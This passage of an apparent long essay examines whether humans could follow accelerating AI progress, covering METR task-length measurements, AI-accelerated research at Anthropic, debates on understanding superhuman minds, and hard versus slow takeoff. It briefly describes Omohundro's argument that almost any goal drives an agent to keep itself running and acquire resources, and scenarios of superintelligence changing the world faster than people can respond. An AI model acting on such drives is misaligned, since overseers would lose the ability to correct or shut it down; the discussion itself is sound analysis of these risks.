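In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) makes a similar comparison within his own family. His grandmother lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and the contraceptive pill in his own lifetime. He concluded that he had seen less technological progress than his parents,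 and less still than his grandparents.

He understates the progress of his own half-century a little. He writes that deaths from stroke continued "practically unabated", but the age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had fallen by about three quarters since 1950. Readers of the article also complained that the result depends on which inventions one lists. Still, few people have seen ordinary life change as much as his grandmother did. She seems to have kept up, since in 1924 she was one of the first in her neighbourhood to own a car.

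Nordmann also objects to extending trends without asking what limits them. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extrapolated that the interfaces would reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they had ignored how hard a user must concentrate to send each bit. The enthusiasts were wrong about the date, but implants later got around much of this limit. In 2023 two research teams reported implants that let paralysed patients produce 62 and 78 words a minute, nearly half the speed of conversation.

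Even steady growth has required a rapidly growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the amount of research that goes into it. They found that it had fallen by a factor of 41 across the American economy since the 1930s. In their best-known example, Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took 18 times as much research by the end as at the start. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites this result along with a steeper decline in medicine. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

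More researchers can make up for falling research productivity, so the world is not necessarily changing more slowly. But the number of human researchers cannot grow forever, as Price's joke about two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog illustrates. Unless machines can do research, progress will slow down when that growth stops.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, have an AI model attempt it, and fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for tasks of each length. The length at which this chance is 50 per cent is the model's "time horizon", or task length. A model with a task length of one hour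 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the model itself takes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks and re-estimated the trend. The table shows the doubling time of the best models' task length with the old and new tasks, and how long a thirtyfold increase would take at the newer rate.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time to grow thirtyfold |
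|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 2.6 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.2 years |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. A growth rate that keeps rising would produce this pattern, but so would a single switch to a faster rate around 2024, because the longer series average the slow years with the fast ones. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks, and changing them alone reduced the latest figure from 109 days to 89.

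Measurements of the longest tasks are the least reliable. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the January table, was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR later warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. It also corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 per cent. METR (2026) noted that the results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as models became too capable for the tasks.

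METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported results in November on a new set of tasks, including much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the best models can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that task length doubles every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, compared with 89 days in the January table. The two sets of tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but these figures give no sign that the growth rate rose further during 2026.

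The horizon does not seem to follow task length. If it did, people would already have lost track of the world. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a task length of three and a half minutes, and a forty-hour week is nearly 700 times as long. With K = 30, the world should have become unintelligible to people from 2023 within about two years, and almost a second time by now. Yet somebody who had slept since March 2023 could learn in an afternoon what AI agents do, even if the news came as a shock.

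Task length also varies widely across kinds of work. METR (2026) found that it was 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's task length for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. The November tests included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when a computer can check them, as in mathematics and programming.

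### Benchmarks and real work

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, to compare models over time. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later estimate, based on data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. So the rate of increase jumped once and then stayed roughly steady. A point on the index has no obvious meaning outside the tests, but the best scores have risen roughly linearly while task length has grown exponentially, so each point seems to correspond to a roughly fixed percentage increase in task length.

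Whether models do as well in ordinary work matters more for the world. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, even though the best models' task length in METR's tests was about a week at the time.

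Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from figures of this kind that forecasters who extrapolate METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Naam is right about the level of ability, but the evidence on how fast it is growing is mixed. OpenAI's agents were more successful in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had been in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they complete around 25 per cent of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds that the length of task agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Agents seem to have some success on longer tasks much sooner than they become reliable at them, and most businesses need reliability.

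### Does AI speed up AI research?

Faster improvement would matter much more if AI were causing it, since better AI might then speed up progress further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside investigation of this so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing researchers.

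METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which improvement since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The measured rate may have risen because Anthropic was catching up with competitors whose models had scored better on the tests, or because its earlier scores understated what its models could do.

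METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that about 80 per cent came from the use of AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also doubted its own estimate because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot examine the argument properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

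In September, Anthropic had reported finding no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes its tests of the model. The gap between this finding and METR's estimate may be small. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI has sped it up by a factor of about 1.8, and METR's confidence interval is too wide to distinguish 1.8 from 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similarly small gap. Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that AI is speeding up the company's research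 but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures when asked about their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave such answers little weight, and in an earlier review METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

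Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made half of a project's work 12 times as fast but didn't speed up the other half, the project would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast until someone automated some of the other half.

### Do the gains compound?

Thorstad thinks that a singularity would require extraordinarily fast growth for an implausibly long time. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would need two decades to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore assume that the growth rate rises, which needs a stronger argument. The philosopher David Chalmers bases his argument on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent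 systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer, which an average person could not have done. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the relationship will hold through many rounds of improvement.

Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that chips are approaching the size of atoms, and that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. He notes that in chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in Elo ratings. This last objection depends heavily on the scale used. An extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that consistently grows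 exponentially, and METR published one a year later.

His objection that ideas get harder to find is more serious, but it also has to be quantified. AI research can sustain itself only if each doubling of AI's capability adds at least as much research effort as the next doubling requires. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014 while the research needed for each rose 18-fold, so each doubling required about 14 per cent more research than the one before. An AI system twice as capable might plausibly add that much effort. In the American economy as a whole, the 41-fold fall in research productivity came while overall productivity doubled no more than about twice, so each doubling required at least six times as much research as the one before. Diminishing returns could therefore stop an intelligence explosion or only slow it a little, depending on which of these cases AI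 research resembles more.

Nobody has measured this well for AI. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. A few weeks later, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress within the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

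These findings are compatible with several futures. The acceleration might have been mostly a one-time jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single leap and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models make that argument hard to maintain. A pseudonymous forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Progress might then continue at the new rate, as a faster exponential, or it might keep accelerating.

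A growth rate can also rise for a while without any feedback. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic's share of the total increased, even if neither company sped up. It would level off as it approached Anthropic's rate.

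The same arithmetic explains why an acceleration could show up late in world output. If a new sector makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy and triples every year, it adds only 0.2 percentage points to economic growth in the first year, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. It adds 0.6 points in the second year and almost 2 in the third. Ordinary growth in world output is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weak evidence about the next five years.

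Another year of data on Anthropic's models should help distinguish a faster exponential from continued acceleration. The company's index has lately been rising by about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading. In late 2027 that rate will still be about 29 if progress has only moved to a faster exponential, but nearly 60 if the growth rate is doubling every year.

The horizon depends heavily on whether the growth rate doubles once or keeps doubling. Suppose the capability that people must understand currently doubles every 15 years, which gives a horizon of 74 years. A single, permanent doubling of its growth rate would reduce this to 37 years, and shortening it to five days would take more than eleven further doublings. If the growth rate instead doubled every year from now on, today's horizon would already be less than six years, and it would shrink to five days in a little over twelve years.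 So far, the evidence for even one doubling comes from a single company's models on tasks that are easy to check.

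## Would minds greater than ours be beyond our understanding at any speed?

Minds greater than ours would probably have some thoughts that no person could follow, however slowly those minds worked or patiently they explained themselves. But nobody has shown that people would understand nothing about them, and people could sometimes predict what such minds would achieve without understanding how. If greater minds are incomprehensible by nature, people can understand the future only up to the day those minds take charge of events, whether capability has been doubling every fifteen years or every week.

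### Vinge's argument about kinds of mind

Vinge first ran into the problem as a young writer. One of his earliest stories, published in 1966, is about the first subject of an experiment in amplifying intelligence, a chimpanzee raised to human level (Vinge 2005, notes for a talk). When Vinge proposed a sequel about a human raised by the same means, the magazine editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. A writer can describe a character stronger than himself, but to report what a much cleverer character thinks, he would have to think of it himself.

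The "opaque wall" in Vinge's 1993 essay is the same obstacle on a larger scale. Galactic empires might once have seemed beyond human characters, but by then even empires spanning a few planets did, presumably because a society able to build one would have built greater minds first.

Vinge's argument depends on a distinction between two ways of being superhuman. He imagines you locked in your home by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Ten years of your planning would take about five minutes of their time, and he has little doubt that you would find a way out. He calls a mind that is human in kind but much faster "weak superhumanity", and a better kind of mind "strong superhumanity". To show the difference, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

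If people stand to a strongly superhuman mind as dogs stand to people, they could not understand its ideas at any speed. A dog would not understand people any better if people slowed down, and a thousand years spent studying one of the superhuman mind's ideas would not help us. A weakly superhuman mind would think like ours but faster, so people would only have trouble keeping up with it. If it ran a million times faster than ours, it would do a thousand years of work in under nine hours. People might need centuries to read the results, but the results would be the kind that human minds produce.

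Vinge keeps this argument separate from the one about acceleration. He lists the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom as perhaps the closest precedent for the singularity, and gives a separate entry to von Neumann's idea that progress might become too complex and rapid to follow. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 interview in which Vinge goes further and says that von Neumann's vision probably won't come true unless superhuman minds arrive.

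Vinge recalled telling a conference panel in the early 1980s that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". Earlier inventions also had unexpected consequences, he said, but people could understand them. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, someone could explain our world to him and he would "come up to speed in a day or two", but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

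A day or two seems too short to explain the present to Twain, who died in 1910. Still, the example shows that people can understand technology they failed to foresee. Twain had poor foresight about technology and lost a fortune backing a typesetting machine that never worked reliably, but he would have had no trouble understanding the machine that beat it. So Vinge agrees that people can still understand the world after a century of ordinary progress, which fits the historical record. His case for a world that people cannot understand depends on the goldfish comparison.

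### Goldfish, butterflies and people who can talk

Hanson replied in the 1998 debate that minds do not form a series of levels, each incomprehensible to those below. A goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it cannot grasp anything abstract, and it presumably doesn't understand other goldfish either. Humans acquired general language, and theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express a very wide range of claims and much more restricted ones. On Hanson's view, anyone with this general ability can learn about a mind unlike their own, and how much they understand depends on how much they know about minds. Physicists, for example, had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought.

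Hanson therefore thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities", as such views usually do, rather than ending at a wall. He also pointed out that Vinge had used existing ideas about minds to work out how strange the new ones might be. Vinge suggested that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. These ideas are odd, but Vinge explained them to ordinary readers in a paragraph.

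Hanson's reply works better for the general nature of a mind than for its thoughts. Most adults could say roughly what a mathematician does, but very few could follow the proof of Fermat's last theorem. Hanson's answer to such limits was that groups of people understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made the same point with the Boeing 747, which he had heard no single person fully understands. But in these cases somebody understands each part. A group would not help with an idea whose parts were all too big for any member to understand.

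Another reply is that humans might be able to predict a few simple things about posthumans without coming anywhere near understanding their thoughts. The programmer Hal Finney made this argument in a September mailing-list discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), where he asked what it would mean for an insect to understand a human. Insects probably don't understand anything, but their instincts amount to a model of the world, and the model covers people fairly well at the level of detail insects need. Butterflies fly away from large animals, some of which are trying to catch them, and lice and cockroaches live off people very successfully.

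That is true, but not very comforting. A cockroach's model of people fails when someone buys insecticide, and the cockroach couldn't have used the model to predict that. Finney's argument shows that a little foresight is possible without any comprehension, but not that it would cover what people most need to know.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He had also come to take seriously the idea that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's. Supported by a vast number of unconscious processes, it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It might be easy to talk to but unable to explain its best ideas, just as people can't explain how they recognise a face.

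The two sides had moved closer by then. In *Singularity*, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he didn't mean "unknowable" literally. But Vinge went back and forth. In a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted by Anderson, he had told Kevin Kelly that things beyond the singularity were "completely unknowable". After he retired from teaching, he told Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side", and in 2008 he still said he was closer to that view than most people were.

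Vinge and Hanson disagreed about whether general language was the last big step of its kind. Vinge thought it was not. In a post to the same discussion, preserved by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that the "innate flexibility of the human mind" had coped with past technological change, but that the coming change would more likely resemble the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Hanson thought that a creature with language had already taken the step that mattered. The animal kingdom contains only one clear example of such a step, so it offers little evidence about whether there are more.

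### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind could understand something that people never could. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained. He draws on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A better machine can therefore differ from it only in speed and capacity. Deutsch thinks explanation works the same way. A greater mind might think faster than we do or remember more, but people can use computers to make up both differences. He says that claiming some explanations would remain closed to us even with such aids amounts to appealing to the supernatural.

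Sullivan had made much the same argument in 1998. He compared the gap between people and greater minds to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, a difference in degree. He wrote that a difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he thought only faith could support the belief that such a gap separates us from greater minds.

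If universality only means being able to carry out any computation, people have it, but that doesn't show they could understand a greater mind, as Deutsch needs it to. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could in principle work through every step of such a mind's thinking. At Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's capacity, 10^14 computations per second, someone doing one step per second would need about three million years to get through even one second of human thought, and would still not understand it at the end. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle's critics often say that the room as a whole understands Chinese, but few of them think that the man does.

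Deutsch knows this, so he claims that people are universal at explaining and not just at computing. That stronger claim has no proof like the one for computers, and his evidence for it is mostly historical. Brains that evolved to find food and mates have worked out what stars are made of and how quantum particles behave, which seems surprising if human understanding is narrowly limited. But a list of what people have understood includes only things they can understand, so it would look just as impressive if the limit were just beyond what we know now.

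Even if Deutsch is right in principle, an explanation may be too long for anyone to take in. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible for 1 to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. A person reading 300 words a minute without sleeping would need roughly 200,000 years to read that much text.

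Any mathematician can understand the result of this proof and check any one step. But nobody can explain why the limit is 7,825 in a way that a person could learn. Someone may yet find a shorter proof that explains it, as Deutsch would expect. But there may be no short reason. In that case, a greater mind with enough memory might see the whole proof at once, and people could only trust it.

Chess provides evidence of both kinds, because programs have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. In one ending, a king, rook and knight can force checkmate against a king and two knights in 262 moves. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and reported that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. But Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues showed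 in 2023 that some superhuman chess can be taught. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had learned by playing against itself, and had four top grandmasters study examples of its moves. All four then did better on new positions that used the same ideas. The sample was tiny, and practice alone may have helped, but the grandmasters seem to have learned something that no human had taught them.

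People could probably understand much of what greater minds discovered, if those minds looked for ideas simple enough to teach. Deutsch may be right that no subject is completely beyond us, but a particular idea can still take longer than a human lifetime to learn. For the people who have to live with its results, that is little different from being unable to understand it.

### Predicting a stronger player

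Chess also shows how someone can predict the result of a game without predicting the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky considers an observer who watches the world champion Garry Kasparov play a much weaker opponent. If she could always say where Kasparov would move next, she would play as well as he does. She can't, but she can be almost certain that he will win.

Predicting the result of one of Kasparov's chess games can be far easier than predicting his moves. Someone who can guess half of his moves has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing forty in a row. But if Kasparov's rating is 800 points higher than his opponent's, the standard Elo formula gives him an expected score of 99 per cent.

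Yudkowsky varies the example to show what the observer knows. Suppose that in each position she gives a probability to every move Kasparov might make, and that her probabilities are well calibrated, so moves she rates at 10 per cent happen a tenth of the time. Suppose Kasparov is then replaced by a machine that picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. She is exactly as uncertain about the machine's next move as she was about his. But she should expect the machine to play far worse, because it will regularly make the mistakes she wrongly thought he might make. She knew that Kasparov's moves, whatever they turned out to be, would lead towards a win.

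To predict that Kasparov will win, she has to know what he wants. In chess this follows from the rules, under which players prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. If he were letting a child win, or playing the variant in which the first player to lose all his pieces wins, her prediction would be the opposite of what happened. She also has to know that he is much better at reaching his goal than his opponent is at stopping him, and that the game leaves room for skill, unlike noughts and crosses, where a careful ten-year-old can avoid losing to any opponent.

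Outside games, the rules don't specify an agent's goal. To predict what a superintelligence would bring about, people would need to know quite precisely which outcomes it preferred to which others. Someone who knows only that it wants people to be happy doesn't know whether it would rather have them lead full lives or keep them permanently drugged. This hardly matters with a weak agent, because it can't get far toward either outcome. A very capable one would probably reach whichever outcome it ranked highest, so a small mistake about its goals could make the prediction completely wrong. People also can't work out its goals from its intelligence alone. Nielsen observed in 1998 that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that very clever beings may have no wish to run other people's lives.

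Bostrom thought people could know a superintelligence's goals because they would choose them. In his contribution to Hanson's debate, he argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake, and that it would have no reason to change them. The people likely to build it hold a fairly small number of plausible values. Each value implies an end state with as much of the valued thing as possible. Bostrom expected the world to end up in one of these states, as if it were running along a track, and he called this the track hypothesis.

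The hypothesis would reduce an unlimited range of futures to a short list, but a lot depends on its exception for mistakes, because a single error in giving a machine its values could lead to an outcome not on the list. Bostrom's example of a mind with strange values is one that wants to fill the universe with park benches. He saw nothing implausible about such a mind, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it. He also conceded that people might know the dominant value and still be unable to work out what a universe that maximised it would look like.

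Some predictions need less knowledge of a mind's goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, an idea Bostrom later developed. Bostrom's 1998 predictions about expansion into space and economic competition didn't need exact knowledge of goals either. But all these predictions are about means, and they would be the same whether a mind wanted resources to cure diseases or to make park benches.

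Nielsen's approach requires no knowledge of goals, because he looked for things that no mind could do. Besides physical limits from relativity and quantum mechanics, he gave an example from computer science called Succinct Circuit Value. A computer can work out an electronic circuit's output from its inputs by going through the gates one after another. This becomes difficult when the computer has only a compressed description of the circuit, since a few pages can describe a circuit with more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve all such problems efficiently, because the time required grows exponentially with the length of the description. Nielsen said this had also been proved for quantum computers, but in 1998 specialists only believed it.

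Limits of this kind would apply to any mind that runs on a computer. Vinge accepted this, and agreed that Nielsen's examples ruled out his earlier suggestion that a posthuman world could reach any goal that humans could state and measure. But knowing what is impossible helps little in predicting which possible things will happen, and a mind that can't solve every large circuit may still be able to solve all the problems it cares about.

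### Popper and Davidson

Two older arguments from philosophy bear on the same question, and neither assumes minds greater than ours. Karl Popper's, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is about foresight. He argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will later discover, and that nobody can therefore predict the future course of history. The second claim is the crucial one, and it holds because someone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this with a man in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it.

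Popper claimed to have a proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If so, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries any more than people can foresee theirs. But the Stone Age man's friends had no trouble understanding the wheel, so the argument gives no reason to think that people would be unable to understand a later world.

Popper's argument also leaves some room for foresight. He did not deny that economists could predict some things, and people can often predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing how. Engineers in the 1970s expected chips to keep improving although nobody had yet invented the methods that would improve them. They were in the same position as Kasparov's observer, who knows the result but not the moves. And since Popper's argument also applied in 1700, it cannot by itself explain why the future would become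 harder to foresee. That would also require discoveries to be coming faster, so that each decade contains more of what nobody could have predicted.

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argues against the idea that a way of thinking could be so different from ours that nobody could translate it into our language. His reason is that if we could make no sense of any of a creature's noises or movements, we would have no reason to believe that it was speaking, or that it had beliefs at all. To find out what a speaker believes, an interpreter has to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and look for the truths they might be about. The interpreter can make sense of a disagreement with the speaker only if they agree about much else.

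Davidson also considers a chain of languages in which we can translate what Saturnians say, and they can translate what Plutonians say, but we cannot translate Plutonian ourselves. This seems like a good model of how people might deal with a greater mind, using slightly cleverer minds as interpreters. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated that statement correctly.

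This is a strong argument against believing that a particular thing has a completely alien mind. It is weaker as an argument that no such mind could exist, because something can exist even if we cannot recognise it. Vinge suggested that people might not notice that a superhuman creation was intelligent and might take it for another force of nature. On Davidson's view, they would have no grounds for calling it intelligent, but it could still change their world.

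Thomas Nagel raised the most damaging objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. We can learn their language and talk with them about most everyday things, but they can't understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. A philosopher among them might use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that their kind could in principle conceive of everything. He would be wrong, and no argument available to him would reveal the mistake.

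Nagel's example shows that two groups could share a language even if one could never understand some of what the other knows, which weakens Hanson's case as well as Davidson's. The nine-year-olds could trade with us, ask us questions and predict that our bridges would stay up. They would understand most of what we told them, but not the physics behind the radio, even if we had a thousand years to teach them. The example doesn't show that there are minds as far beyond us as we are beyond the nine-year-olds.

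## Could people follow change that happened in days?

If a century of change happened in a few days, people could follow it only in outline, and no court or parliament could respond before it was over. If it took a decade, individuals might keep up with a narrow part of it, but institutions would struggle. Much depends on whether the change could proceed without people.

### Hard takeoff

Change that happens in days is usually called a hard takeoff. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* describes it as a passage through the singularity that takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may never agree on when it began or ended. Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff, but he thought a hard one would resemble an avalanche or an earthquake and might be impossible to plan for rationally. A hard takeoff could start as a side effect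 of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race.

If those 100 hours contained as much change as an ordinary century, the world would be changing about 8,800 times faster than normal. Anyone who slept for eight hours would miss eight years' worth of change.

In a 2008 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge imagined a research group trying variations on a theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. His reasons for taking this seriously were the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm and the rise of humans, who could change things far faster than other animals.

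The Slammer worm spread in January 2003. At first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached about 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. Nobody could have intervened in that time, but network engineers worked out what was happening with little trouble and began blocking the worm within hours. Slammer infected only existing computers that shared a known flaw, and it did not become more capable as it spread. The episode is therefore evidence that finished software can spread very quickly, but not that software can improve itself at that speed.

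Vinge had explained the comparison with animals in 1993, writing that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. If machines thought ten thousand times faster than people, they would do a century's thinking in under four days, close to his 100 hours. But this covers only the thinking. People have been able to solve problems faster than evolution for tens of thousands of years, and for most of that time the world changed slowly, because their ideas also needed tools, materials and other people.

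Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides takeoffs into three kinds, which AI Impacts lists. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The clock starts when a machine reaches roughly human level and stops when it is radically superintelligent. Bostrom models its progress as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

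Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Effort should rise sharply once the machine itself supplies most of it. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, it grows even faster. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

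His timescale covers only changes in the machine. A machine could become superintelligent over a weekend while roads, hospitals and laws stayed the same.

### Why the world might lag behind the machine

Max More, a philosopher and one of the thirteen commentators of 1998, relied on this gap when he predicted a "surge" instead of a singularity. He doubted that human-level machines would quickly produce superhuman ones. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and they haven't made anybody fundamentally cleverer. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Even if superintelligence arrived suddenly, it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies to change much, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Companies, he noted, used computers for decades before they reorganised their work enough to benefit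 much from them.

If More is right, most people should be able to keep pace. A change that needs people's work or consent can't leave them all behind, because it can't continue without them. But this holds only while people remain necessary, and anyone who wants faster progress has a reason to remove the steps that require a human. More thought the pace would depend heavily on how many superintelligences there were. A few would have to fit into the existing economy, but millions could trade with one another and would have less need to wait for us.

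In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) measured takeoff by the growth of the economy rather than the progress of the machine. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate.

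Christiano expected a slow AI takeoff. He argued that a somewhat worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build very powerful AI before anybody builds incredibly powerful AI. The weaker version should already transform the economy. He thought this argument had a great record with past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. If he is right, people will get a few years of unmistakable warning, or about one presidential term.

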